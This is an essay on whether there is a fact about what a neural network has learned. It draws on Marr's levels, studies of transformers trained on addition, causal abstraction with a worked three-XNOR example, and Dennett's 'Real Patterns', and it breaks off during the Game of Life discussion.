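# Is there a fact about what a neural network has learned? Levels of description in interpretability

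## The question and the levels of description

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, called weights. During training, a program gradually changes the weights until the network's outputs match a set of examples. Nobody writes down a method for the task, so the developers end up with a system that works but no account of how it works. Interpretability researchers try to supply that account, and they do so in very different forms. One researcher lists a few dozen components, another states an algorithm, and another credits the network with knowledge or a goal. Interpretability researchers and philosophers disagree about whether such descriptions report facts about the network or whether the researcher picks one from many acceptable descriptions.

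Addition makes a good test case because anyone can check the answers. In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained 46 small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) to add or subtract numbers of 5 to 15 digits. Each network reads a problem such as 555+448= one character at a time, then writes the answer from left to right. They tested each network on a million problems, and 29 got fewer than ten wrong. A single five-digit adder from this set can be described in at least five ways.

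By its weights, it is roughly ten million numbers and a recipe for multiplying and adding them.

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that carries out one task, so describing a network by its circuit gives a much smaller description. In a five-digit adder, Quirke and colleagues counted 152 nodes, each of them one component at one position in the text, and marked 48 as useful. When they overwrote the other 104 with average values, the network kept 94 percent of its accuracy. When they kept a random set of 48 nodes instead, accuracy fell to zero. A harsher way of overwriting the other 104 left 62 percent, so the 48 useful nodes account for most of the network's accuracy but perhaps not all of it.

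At the level of its algorithm, the network adds by working out carries before it writes the answer. Schoolchildren start from the right, but the network writes the leading digit first, and in 555+448 that digit depends on a carry that begins in the last column. The algorithm therefore sorts each column into one of three classes. A column whose digits sum to 8 or less gets 0, since it cannot produce a carry, and one that sums to 10 or more gets 1, since it always does. A column that sums to 9 gets U, for uncertain, because it produces a carry only if one arrives from the right. No carry can arrive in the units column, so a 9 there gets 0. The algorithm then combines the classes from left to right, keeping the first of two classes unless it is U, in which case it takes the second. The columns of 555+448 give U, U and 1. U with U gives U, and U with 1 gives 1, so the answer starts with 1. For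 each remaining digit, the algorithm adds any incoming carry to the column's sum and takes the last digit of the result, which gives 0, 0 and 3.

We can describe the network by the function it computes, which maps pairs of numbers to their sums, or by what it knows, which is how to add.

The function is a behavioural description because it specifies only which outputs the network gives for which inputs. The circuit and the algorithm are mechanistic descriptions because they specify the internal parts and causal steps that produce those outputs. "Knows how to add" is harder to classify because it sounds like a description of behaviour, but most people who say it mean more than that the network gives the right answers.

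### Marr's three levels

The usual scheme for sorting such descriptions comes from David Marr, a vision neuroscientist who in 1982 proposed three levels for explaining any machine that processes information. The computational level covers what the machine does and why that suits its task. The algorithmic level covers how the machine represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps that turn inputs into outputs. The implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

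*Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the scheme with a supermarket cash register. At the computational level, the register adds. At the algorithmic level, it could use decimal, binary or Roman numerals, and with decimals it would add the units first and carry leftwards. At the implementational level, it could be mechanical or silicon. The paper also gives a sample claim about a language model at each level. At the computational level, the model can complete sentences grammatically. At the algorithmic level, it locates the subject, identifies whether the subject is singular or plural, and then finds the matching verb form. At the implementational level, a particular set of neurons encodes the subject's number. For the adder, the function is at the computational level, the sorting of columns is at the algorithmic level,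 and the circuit and weights are at the implementational level.

The labels can mislead, since Marr's "computational" level contains no computing steps. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing consciousness in AI, calls the name confusing and matches the level with its own "behavioural" one. It also splits implementation into three levels, so the total number of levels need not be three.

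A claim at one level can be right while a claim at the level below is wrong. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that rules and symbols may correctly describe the problem that people solve when they think, even if their mechanism for solving it is closer to a neural network that approximates those rules. One algorithm can also have several implementations. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, studied two-layer networks in which the first layer mostly adds the digits in each column, while the second works out where a carry belongs and applies it. A different arrangement of parts might implement the same algorithm.

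### Level against generality

Marr's levels differ in abstraction, which is how much detail about the network a description leaves out. Descriptions also differ in generality, which is how wide a range of inputs they cover. For example, "it adds numbers below 1,000" and "it adds" are at the same level because both describe only the function, but "it adds" is far more general. "It adds numbers below 1,000" and "it sorts columns and resolves carries for numbers below 1,000" cover the same inputs at different levels.

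An earlier adder shows why the difference matters. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a single-layer network on 1.8 million of the ten billion possible five-digit problems. It did well overall and could handle 45+55=100, but it was unreliable on problems like 445+555=1000, where a carry has to cross several columns. The claim that this network adds five-digit numbers is therefore false, but it becomes roughly right with an exception for long carries. Both versions of the claim are at the same level of description. The researchers did use the mechanism to find the limit. They worked out that a typical answer digit draws on only three columns, predicted that long carries would fail, and then confirmed it by testing.

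Test scores can hide a gap like this. Quirke and colleagues put the accuracy of the one-layer network at 99 percent. That is also the pass mark in a public contest, maintained by Papailiopoulos, for the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers. The contest tests each network on 10,000 unseen problems. In only about 0.3 percent of random ten-digit problems does a carry have to pass through three or more columns that sum to 9, so a network could fail all of these and still pass. The same doubt applies, less strongly, to the better adders. A million test problems is one ten-thousandth of the five-digit total, and a network built for five digits has never been given a six-digit number. The unqualified claim that it adds therefore goes well beyond what the tests show.

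### Three questions and two senses of "normative"

"Is there a fact about what the network has learned?" is really three questions.

1. Once the level is fixed, is a description at that level true or false?
2. Is one level privileged, so that the description at that level gives what the network really learned?
3. If no level is privileged, what selects the level a researcher should use?

A description can be true without being at the right level. Whether 48 nodes preserve most of the adder's accuracy doesn't depend on anyone's purposes, but even if they do, circuits may not be the right level at which to describe the adder. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that a network that generalises well contains a single idealised explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers can match or miss. They also argue that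 the best explanation depends on the interpreter's values, since someone who needs guarantees about a critical system wants a finer account than someone who only wants to monitor or steer it. These views are compatible because the first is about whether an explanation is true and the second is about which explanation to choose.

If values do select the level, the selection is a normative choice, meaning that it answers to aims or standards and that facts about the network alone do not settle it. Philosophers also use "normative" for a standard of correctness, which makes some outputs right and others mistakes. Quirke and colleagues report that the one-layer network answered 555+446 with 0901. The correct sum is 1001, but 0901 is the right answer under a rule that adds each column and passes on a carry only when the column's own two digits produce one. Calling 0901 a mistake therefore requires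 taking addition as the standard, whether that standard comes from the training data, the designers' intentions or the users' needs.

The two senses are independent. Someone might think that training fixes the standard of correctness as a matter of fact, but that researchers are free to choose their level of description. The reverse combination is also possible.

### What a complete trace leaves out

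The lowest level has an obvious claim to be privileged, because a researcher can print every multiplication and addition between an input x and the output y. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this trace the "straightforward explanation" and note that it amounts to a formal proof that f(x) = y. Every network has one for every input.

They also say that it is typically a poor one, neither concise nor illuminating, and the adder supports this. The trace for 555+448 lists millions of operations ending in 1003, with no indication of which ones mattered. It covers only that problem, and someone who read all of it would learn hardly anything about 445+555. Davies and Khakzar (2024) make the same point using Marr's levels in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*. Without some interpretation, they argue, a researcher can only call the network's internal vectors its representations and the whole computation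 from input to output its algorithm, which is trivially true of any network. Shortening the trace would not be enough, since, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi remark, a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand.

Two people can agree on every number in the trace and still disagree about what the network has learned. Their disagreement then cannot be about undiscovered facts at the lowest level of description, which narrows the dispute.

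### "It only predicts the next token"

A similar move is common in arguments about language models. Developers first train these models to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Some critics conclude that a language model cannot reason or understand because it only predicts tokens. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) call this inference the re-description fallacy, in which a critic denies that a system has some capacity merely because a less abstract, more deflationary description of it is available. A piano can be described as a set of hammers that strike strings, but it still produces harmony. The critic also needs evidence that a system of this type cannot implement the capacity. In the second part of the work, Millière and Buckner add that such a re-description cannot settle a debate about causal mechanisms.

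The adder is also a next-token predictor. It outputs only probabilities for each character of the answer, and Quirke and colleagues trained it to give the correct characters high probability. The description fits the one-layer network equally well, although the two networks fail on different problems. It would also fit an imaginary machine that looked up each sum in a giant table. So "it predicts the next token" is true of all three but doesn't explain how any of them works. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) argues that people who describe a model this way have already gone one level above "it crunches numbers", and that their reasons for doing so are also reasons to go a little further.

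None of this shows that a language model has the capacity in question. Millière and Buckner take seriously the possibility that it works like a machine the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981, which passes for intelligent by retrieving answers that people wrote in advance. Retrieval is an implausible explanation for the adder, because a list of ten billion problems will not fit into ten million weights. No such simple calculation is available for a large language model, which was trained on a sizeable share of the internet, possibly including the test question and its answer.

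### Looking inside

Researchers looking for mechanisms often start by looking for features. A feature is a property of the input, or a concept, that some pattern of internal activity represents. He and colleagues give edges in an image and the Golden Gate Bridge as examples. In the adder, whether a column will produce a carry is a plausible feature. Quirke and colleagues found that the activity of certain components falls into three clusters, one each for 0, 1 and U.

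One way to find a feature is to train a probe, a small separate classifier that predicts a property from the network's internal activity. Davies and Khakzar describe a probe that receives a language model's activity for each word of a sentence and labels the word as a noun, a verb and so on. If the probe succeeds, the information is probably in the activity, but the network may not use it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment could work out the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word. A powerful probe may also learn the task by itself, and then its accuracy is weak evidence about the network.

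Researchers get stronger evidence from an intervention, in which they set an internal value by hand and observe what changes downstream. Quirke and colleagues copied activity from one problem into another so that only the deciding carry changed. Only the answer digit that depended on that carry flipped, and control swaps that left the carry unchanged had no such effect. This is good evidence that the network uses the carry. Negative results are harder to interpret because the adder has spare copies and no single node turned out to be necessary. A part may still be in use even if removing it has no visible effect.

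In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) identify four ways interpretability researchers use the word "mechanistic". The narrowest requires causal evidence of this type, so a probe alone does not support a mechanistic description in that sense.

### Four positions

People who accept all these results can still disagree about what the results describe. Realists hold that a trained network contains an algorithm to be discovered, and many of them test a proposed algorithm by causal abstraction, which checks whether interventions on the algorithm's variables and on the matching network states have matching effects. Pluralists hold that descriptions at several levels can be true at once, since each captures a regularity that the others miss. Pragmatists hold that the right level depends on the description's purpose, so an engineer and a regulator may rightly describe the same network differently.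 Sceptics about rules, following the philosopher Saul Kripke, argue that no fact about the network settles whether it follows addition or some other rule that has given the same answers so far.

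## The view that a network contains an algorithm to be discovered

A realist about the five-digit adder holds that the network already had a method for handling carries before Quirke and colleagues studied it, and that their description of that method could have been wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend a general version of this claim, which they call the Explanatory View. It holds that trained networks contain implicit explanations of their own behaviour, which interpretability researchers can extract.

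Their argument starts from generalisation, the ability to handle inputs that weren't in the training data. A network generalises by exploiting regularities in the data, and they argue that structure forms inside it as it learns to do this. By structure they mean that a short description can replace a long list of observations. For example, the equation for an idealised pendulum, together with its starting conditions, can replace a record of its position at each moment. An ideal explanation of a network, which they call its ur-explanation, would use the structure the network has learned to account for its behaviour on some range of inputs. They don't expect every ur-explanation to be interesting, since some networks memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty heuristics.

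### What counts as extracting the explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi count an explanation as mechanistic only if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. Many true statements about a network do not meet all four criteria.

A model-level explanation concerns the network alone. A chatbot is a larger system that combines a language model with a procedure for picking tokens and perhaps some tools or a second model. Reading a chatbot's written reasoning to explain its answer may be useful, but it isn't a model-level explanation because it explains the larger system.

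An ontic explanation mentions only real things. "The pen fell off the desk because the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed the pen" puts its causes in a sensible order, but it isn't ontic because there is no aether. A causal-mechanistic explanation gives the steps from cause to effect. "The cube is heavy because it consists of tungsten atoms" mentions only real things but gives no such steps. Neither does a general law. "The heated rod got longer because metals expand when heated" leaves out the mechanism, which is that the rod's atoms vibrate more vigorously and so sit further apart. Statements of purpose, such as "the heart is for pumping blood", don't qualify either. A falsifiable explanation is one that an experiment could show to be wrong.

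The ontic requirement is the hardest to check in a network, because nobody can see a feature the way they can see a pen. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for deciding when a pattern of activity really represents a property. The activity has to carry information about the property, and the network has to use that information. The activity must also be able to misrepresent the property. If a researcher patches in activity that normally goes with the property, the network should tend to treat its input as having the property even when it doesn't. The swapped carries in the adder fit this description.

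### Matching the steps as well as the answers

On this view, researchers should aim for explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that the intermediate states it predicts at each layer match the network's activity there. For example, a description of the adder as using the schoolbook method, with carries passing leftwards from the units column, would predict every correct answer. It would be explanatorily faithful only if the network also computed those carries in that order.

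Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the no-miracles argument, with which the philosopher Hilary Putnam defended realism about science, to support the claim that there is something for an explanation to match. Scientific theories make accurate new predictions, which would be a miracle if the theories were far from the truth, so they are probably close to the truth and the entities they posit probably exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this argument both to networks and to explanations of them. Networks make accurate predictions on new data, so their internal representations probably correspond to real structure in the data. Similarly, if a researcher's explanation accurately predicts a network's activity layer by layer, and the activity also meets Harding's criteria under intervention, the explanation is probably close to the ur-explanation.

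In the first application, the one-layer adder's high accuracy is evidence that it had learned some structure. That structure was not addition, so the accuracy was not enough to identify it.

The second application is stronger because it requires correct predictions about the inside of the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite Neel Nanda and colleagues' 2023 analysis of a network that does modular arithmetic (arithmetic that wraps round, as on a clock face) as an explanation that may meet this standard. They concede that some other explanations fit less well layer by layer, and that the statistical tests researchers run may be much too weak. They also conclude that the ur-explanation is unique, but their argument does not establish this. Two accounts with different amounts of detail can both be close to the truth if both predict the network's activity well.

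### The argument from biology

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, reach a similar position by comparing networks with organisms. Designers choose a network's layers and connections, but training gives its parts specialised roles that designers usually don't anticipate. Kästner and Crook therefore recommend that researchers study a complex network as biologists study a living thing, by working out its functional organisation, meaning which parts matter, what each does and how they work together. Biologists break a capacity into sub-tasks (decomposition) and assign each sub-task to a part (localisation). Sometimes they also test their account by rebuilding the system (recomposition).

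The main case for this view is the work of Chris Olah and colleagues, published in the online journal *Distill*, on InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Olah's team generated images that activated particular neurons as strongly as possible, and used them to sort the neurons in the first five layers into families, such as those that respond to lines or to curves. They then traced the connections of the curve neurons back towards the input, and found that filters for simple edge-like patterns feed detectors for rudimentary lines. These feed detectors for lines and early curves, which feed the curve detectors. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but a few sentences are enough to describe its algorithm.

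To rule out the possibility that the curve neurons were responding to a fixed set of curved objects, the team tested them on artificial images and found that changing a curve's fill or colour made no difference. One member then set the weights of a new network by hand according to the team's account, and it responded to the same images much as the original did. This result is good evidence that the algorithm is sufficient for detecting curves. The evidence that InceptionV1 uses the algorithm comes mainly from tracing that network's connections, since a differently organised network might have given similar responses.

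Kästner and Crook argue that this type of knowledge helps predict failures. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, classified an apple as a phone if someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability testing had not revealed this error. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

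Some critics doubt that networks divide into parts with distinct roles. Kästner and Crook reply that the parts need not be neurons or layers, that a system can be more or less decomposable, and that researchers can only find out how decomposable a network is by trying to decompose it. On this reply, realism is a hypothesis about each network and might be false for some.

### Causal abstraction

Realists need a way to tell whether a network really contains a proposed algorithm, and most of them now use causal abstraction. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) proposes it as an account of what it takes for any system, including a brain, to implement an algorithm.

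The account treats both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism that determines its value from those of certain other variables. Running the model means first setting the variables that depend on no others, then computing the rest from them. In a network, the variables are the inputs, hidden units and outputs.

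A hard intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant, so the variable keeps one value regardless of the other variables' values. In an interchange intervention, the constant comes from another run. A researcher runs the model on a "source" input, records the variable's value, and then runs the model on a "base" input while holding the variable at that value.

Let L be the network (the low-level model) and H the algorithm (the high-level one). The definition uses two translations. The alignment map, τ, translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. H is an abstraction of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

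τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Here L_i is the network with intervention i in place, and H_ω(i) is the algorithm with the translated intervention in place. To compute the left side, the researcher intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. To compute the right side, the researcher translates the intervention, applies it to the algorithm and runs that. Both sides must always give the same state. Setting the inputs counts as an intervention, so the network's ordinary outputs must match the algorithm's. The results must also match when internal values are changed, which makes the test stricter than any behavioural one.

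In the simplest case, which Geiger, Harding and Icard call constructive abstraction, each variable of the algorithm corresponds to its own group of units in the network.

### A worked example with three gates

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate the definition with a circuit of three XNOR gates. An XNOR gate outputs 1 if its two inputs are the same and 0 if they differ. The circuit has four binary inputs, A1 to A4. The first gate compares A1 with A2 and outputs B1, and the second compares A3 with A4 and outputs B2. The third compares B1 with B2 and outputs the answer, C, which is 1 if the inputs match in both pairs or in neither.

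The network has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Every unit after the inputs computes a weighted sum and then applies ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. The weighted sums in the first hidden layer are x1 − x2, x2 − x1, x3 − x4 and x4 − x3. If the first two inputs match, the first two units are both 0, and if they differ, one unit is 1 and the other is 0. The last two units compare the second pair of inputs in the same way.

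Let p be the sum of the first two units and q the sum of the other two. Each sum is 1 if the two members of its pair differ and 0 if they match. The second hidden layer computes p − q, q − p, p and q. The output unit takes their weighted sum, with weights 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99. An output of 0 translates into C = 1, and any output above 0 into C = 0.

The alignment map pairs each network input with the matching circuit input. It translates the first two hidden units into B1, which is 1 if the two units are equal and 0 if they aren't, and translates the next two into B2 in the same way. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the circuit.

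For the input 1, 0, 0, 1, the first hidden layer is also 1, 0, 0, 1, so p and q are both 1. The second hidden layer is 0, 0, 1, 1. The output unit's sum is −0.99 − 0.99 = −1.98, which ReLU turns into 0, and the network's answer is 1. In the circuit, both pairs differ, so B1 and B2 are both 0 and C is 1.

We now swap B1, using 1, 1, 0, 0 as the source input. That input sets the first two hidden units to 0. Putting those values into the run on 1, 0, 0, 1 changes the first hidden layer to 0, 0, 0, 1, so p is 0 and q is still 1. The second hidden layer becomes 0, 1, 0, 1, and the output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. That is above 0, so the network's answer flips to 0. In the circuit, the same swap sets B1 to 1 and leaves B2 at 0, so C also flips to 0.

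Every other case works out in the same way:

| First pair | Second pair | p | q | Sum before the last ReLU | Network's answer | Circuit's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| match | match | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| differ | match | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| match | differ | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| differ | differ | 1 | 1 | −1.98 | 1 | 1 |

These rows cover all 16 inputs and every interchange intervention on B1 and B2, because a swap can only replace p or q with another 0 or 1. The circuit is therefore an abstraction of the network. This holds only if the last two weights are negative, so a copy that prints them as 0.99 is missing the minus signs. With positive weights, the sum in the bottom row would be 1.98, and the network's answer would be 0 when both pairs differ.

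The match fails for some values that a researcher could force on the units. Suppose someone sets the first two hidden units to 5 while the second pair of inputs match. The two units are equal, so B1 and the answer should both be 1. But p is now 10, the output is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, and the network answers 0. No input produces two 5s, and Geiger, Harding and Icard restrict constructive abstraction to interventions that stay within what happens on actual inputs. A claim that a network implements an algorithm in this sense is therefore about a particular range of inputs.

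### Searching for the map

The gates in this example occupy separate groups of units because somebody designed the network that way. In a trained network, one unit usually contributes to several variables. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this difficulty with a tiny network that computes "and", which is true only if both inputs are true. The network rotates the two inputs (1 for true, 0 for false) by 20 degrees, stores the result in two hidden units, and outputs true if the units add up to more than 1.8.

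The network gets all four input pairs right but fails an interchange test on its separate units. On the input false-true, the hidden units are −0.34 and 0.94. On true-true, the first unit is 0.60. If the first unit stored the first input, copying 0.60 into the false-true run should make the output true. But after the copy, the units add up to only 1.54, so the output stays false. The test failed because it looked for each variable in a single unit. If the researcher first rotates the pair of values back by 20 degrees, the two inputs separate and every swap works.

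Distributed alignment search, introduced by Geiger, Wu and colleagues, searches for such a rotation automatically. It runs the network on a base input and a source input and rotates the hidden activity from both. It then copies the coordinates assigned to one variable from the source to the base, rotates the result back and runs the rest of the network. Gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment that also trains networks) changes the rotation to bring the output closer to what the proposed algorithm would produce if the same variable were swapped. The network's own weights stay fixed. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the result as dividing the hidden activity into one subspace for each variable and a leftover subspace for activity irrelevant to the algorithm.

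In the original method, researchers had to find by trial and error how many dimensions each variable needed. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) made this number a learned parameter and applied the method to Alpaca, a language model.

The score is interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score for every variable indicates that interventions on the network and the algorithm always have the same effect. The paper classes the method as one that starts with a candidate algorithm and then looks for it in the network. A high score therefore supports an algorithm that somebody has already thought of, and a low score may only mean that the search missed the right map.

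The best-known success involves the same three gates. Psychologists have long used a task in which subjects see two pairs of objects and judge whether the relation within the first pair (same or different) also holds within the second. Humans and chimpanzees have done this but pigeons have not, and some researchers argued that it requires symbolic rules that neural networks lack. Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a simple network that solved the task perfectly. Using distributed alignment search, they found a map under which the three-gate algorithm scored 100 percent. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that no map from separate groups of units to the gates had worked, but a rotation was enough.

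When the score is just short of perfect, researchers can describe the network in more than one way. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a network that treats one mismatched pair as a match but otherwise copies the circuit perfectly. A researcher can say that it approximates the three gates and sometimes errs, or that it exactly implements a circuit with an exception built in. The strict criterion favours the second description. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that the first may still explain more, perhaps because simpler algorithms tend to predict better. The one-layer adder can likewise be described as doing addition with errors or as following a narrower rule without error.

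Researchers also have to decide how complicated a map may be. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a second circuit that computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. It also computes whether the first pair match, but nothing else uses that result. A suitable map still turns this circuit into the three-gate one, but setting B1 by hand then means rewiring the second circuit so that its answer depends only on the last two inputs. They are inclined to say that the second circuit implements the three-gate one in a minimal sense, but they deny that every true claim of implementation explains much. Most work on language models allows only linear maps, such as rotations. Later proofs and experiments show that without such a limit, far too many algorithms meet the criterion.

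Successful predictions provide some independent support for the simpler maps. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite 2025 work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would perform on altered tasks. In one example, a model has to judge whether a price lies between two numbers, and the altered version gives the price in Turkish lira. If a map were merely tailored to the original examples, we would have little reason to expect it to help with the new ones.

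### Several algorithms can pass the same test

Causal abstraction can show that a network contains an algorithm, but it does not pick out a single level of description. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out the formal theory, notes that exact translations between causal models can be chained, so if one algorithm is an abstraction of the network and a second is an abstraction of the first, the second is also an abstraction of the network. The paper gives the example of assembly code, which is a fully precise description of what a computer does but leaves out some of the detail of how the hardware operates on bits of memory.

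The three-gate network has at least three such descriptions. One is an algorithm more detailed than the circuit, with four detectors, one for each unit in the first hidden layer. One detector is on if x1 is 1 and x2 is 0, another is on in the reverse case, and the other two do the same for x3 and x4. A pair differs if either of its detectors is on, and the answer is 1 if both pairs differ or neither does. This algorithm passes the test even when a researcher switches single detectors on or off. The three-gate circuit also passes, although it omits which member of a pair was 1. A one-step algorithm that goes straight from the four inputs to the answer passes too, but any network that answers correctly would pass the test for that algorithm, so it adds nothing to a behavioural description.

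Geiger, Wu and colleagues found the same issue in a language model. They fine-tuned it to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". An algorithm with one internal variable, recording whether the first word entails the second, scored 100 percent. Further analysis showed that the activity that seemed to encode this relation split into two parts, each representing one of the words. The sameness variables in the pairs task did not split this way, and the researchers concluded that the network had represented the relation itself only in that task. The scores alone could not distinguish the two cases because both algorithms had scored perfectly.

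Explanatory faithfulness also does not determine the right level of description. If the standard is a close match with the network's activity at every layer, a complete trace of the network's operations meets it perfectly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rule out the trace by asking for an explanation in terms of learned structure, but that structure could still be described as four detectors or as three gates.

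According to Kästner and Crook, a system is opaque to someone who doesn't know about the elements that matter for that person's goals, and a fairly abstract description is sometimes enough to remove the opacity. Although this makes opacity depend on the person's interests, they still treat the curve circuit as a real part of InceptionV1 that researchers discovered. A realist can accept that all the algorithms that pass the relevant tests are really in the network, but then needs a further reason to say that one of them is what the network has learned.

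## The view that several levels of description are true at once

Pluralists see no need for that further reason. They hold that the four detectors and the three gates can both be true descriptions of the network, because each captures a real regularity. They then need a way to tell real regularities from imagined ones. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed the best-known test in *Real Patterns* (1991).

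Dennett defended a milder realism about beliefs than the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that beliefs are real only if they correspond to structures in the brain. Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to replace talk of beliefs. Dennett compared a belief to a centre of gravity, which is a mathematical point and not a piece of matter. He contrasted this with his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he had ever lost. The two points are equally well defined, but only the centre of gravity helps anyone predict how things move. He argued that talk of beliefs is justified in the same way, because people who attribute beliefs to others can predict what they will do. Philosophers have since extended the idea to the objects of the sciences in general, as Ladyman recounts in *Patterns All The Way Up*.

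### The compression test

Dennett illustrates his test with six pictures, which he calls frames. Each has ten rows of ninety dots. The program that printed them alternated ten black dots with ten white ones, which gives five black bars, and added random noise. The noise affected 1 percent of the dots in frame D, 10 percent in B, 25 percent in A and C, 33 percent in E and 50 percent in F. The bars are obvious in D and invisible in F.

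Anyone can transmit a frame exactly by sending what Dennett calls the bit map, which is 900 bits, one for each dot. Following the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, he counts a series as random if no exact description of it is shorter than the bit map. If a shorter description exists, the data contain a real pattern, whether or not anyone has found that description.

For frame D, one such description is the rule for the bars followed by a list of the dots that break it. Suppose the rule takes 50 bits and stating the number of exceptions takes 10 bits. Each exception's position takes another 10 bits, which is enough for any dot because ten binary digits can count up to 1,023. Frame D has 9 exceptions, so the whole description takes 50 + 10 + 90 = 150 bits, a sixth of the length of the bit map.

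The same method fails for frame B, because listing its 90 exceptions takes 900 bits, and the rule adds more. Listing positions is wasteful because it also encodes their order, which doesn't matter. The sender can instead number every possible set of 90 dots and send the number of the right set, which takes only 418 bits. With this method, every frame except F passes the test.

| Frame | Exceptions | Bits with a plain list | Bits with numbered sets |
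|---|---|---|---|
| D | 9 | 150 | 130 |
| B | 90 | 960 | 478 |
| A and C | 225 | 2,310 | 785 |
| E | 297 | 3,030 | 878 |
| F | 450 | 4,560 | 955 |

Frame E passes by only 22 bits, and it would fail if the rule took 75 bits instead of 50. In frame F, half the dots break the rule, so stating it only makes the message longer. Dennett asks whether a shorter description exists, not whether somebody has one, because a person who knew only the plain list would wrongly conclude that frame B was random.

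### How much error for how much brevity

Dennett describes three attitudes to the noise in frame A, only one of which requires an exact copy. Someone who cares about every dot will describe the frame as bars with a list of exceptions. Someone who cares how much noise there is, but not where it falls, will call it bars with 25 percent noise, and will count frame C as the same pattern. Someone who ignores the noise will just call the frame bars.

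Two people can also find different patterns in the same data. Suppose that two observers, Jones and Brown, are describing a new frame. Jones uses the rule for bars, which takes 60 bits including the number of exceptions. Brown adds a clause, costing another 100 bits, which places every edge in the bottom three rows one dot further to the right. Each row has eight edges, so the two rules disagree about 24 dots. Say that Jones is right about 7 of these and Brown about 17, and that 13 other dots break both rules. Jones then has 17 + 13 = 30 exceptions, and Brown has 7 + 13 = 20. With a plain list at 10 bits per exception, the totals are:

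- Jones: 60 + 300 = 360 bits
- Brown: 160 + 200 = 360 bits

The two rules are equally long, and each saves 540 bits. Brown and Jones also disagree about which dots are noise, since 7 of the dots Brown lists as exceptions fit Jones's rule.

In Dennett's own version, Jones and Brown bet on the next dot. Jones uses a simple rule and allows for many errors. Brown has found a pattern in what Jones treats as noise, so his rule is more complicated but is wrong only about 5 percent of the time. Brown calls Jones's pattern a mere appearance. Jones replies that he can place more bets because his rule is so easy to use, and that he would be broke if his pattern were an illusion. Dennett thinks both patterns are real.

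Whether a rule shortens the data and how often its predictions come true are matters of fact, whatever anyone thinks of the rule. But the observer decides how many errors to accept in return for a shorter or quicker rule. According to Dennett, that decision may depend on how dangerous errors are and how much calculation the observer can do.

We face the same choice with the one-layer adder. A pluralist can accept both "it adds, with some errors" and the longer description that makes an exception for long carries, and still prefer the longer one when the network is used for accounting.

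Dennett also thinks that two accounts can conflict without either being the correct one. He imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who each predict Ella's behaviour from the beliefs and desires they attribute to her. Both do well in the long run, but they sometimes disagree, even about whether she will kill herself. Dennett holds that if each is sometimes right when they disagree, and neither can find a pattern in the results that would improve his account, then no deeper fact determines which account describes her real beliefs.

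Dennett makes a similar claim about machines. Two people might agree exactly about what a device will do but attribute different programs to it, and so disagree about which outputs are errors. He says the question of which program it is really running has no answer. A realist can object that the two programs may have different intermediate steps, and that interventions on the device could tell them apart. Dennett's claim is therefore most plausible for programs that pass all such tests equally well.

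### Levels in the Game of Life

Jones's and Brown's rules for the frame are at the same level of description, since both are about dots. To show real patterns at different levels, Dennett uses the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. The game uses a grid of cells, each of which is on or off. A cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If two are on, the cell stays as it is. If three are on, the cell is on at the next step, and for any other number it is off. This rule and the starting arrangement determine everything that happens afterwards.

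A glider is a group of five cells that reappears after four steps, one cell further down and one to the right. Nothing moves at the level of cells, because each cell stays in its place, but at the level of gliders an object travels across the grid, and its path is easy to predict. To find where a glider will be after 400 steps, someone could apply the rule to every cell of a 200-by-200 grid at each step, which takes 16 million updates, or divide 400 by 4 and conclude that it will be 100 cells further down and 100 to the right.

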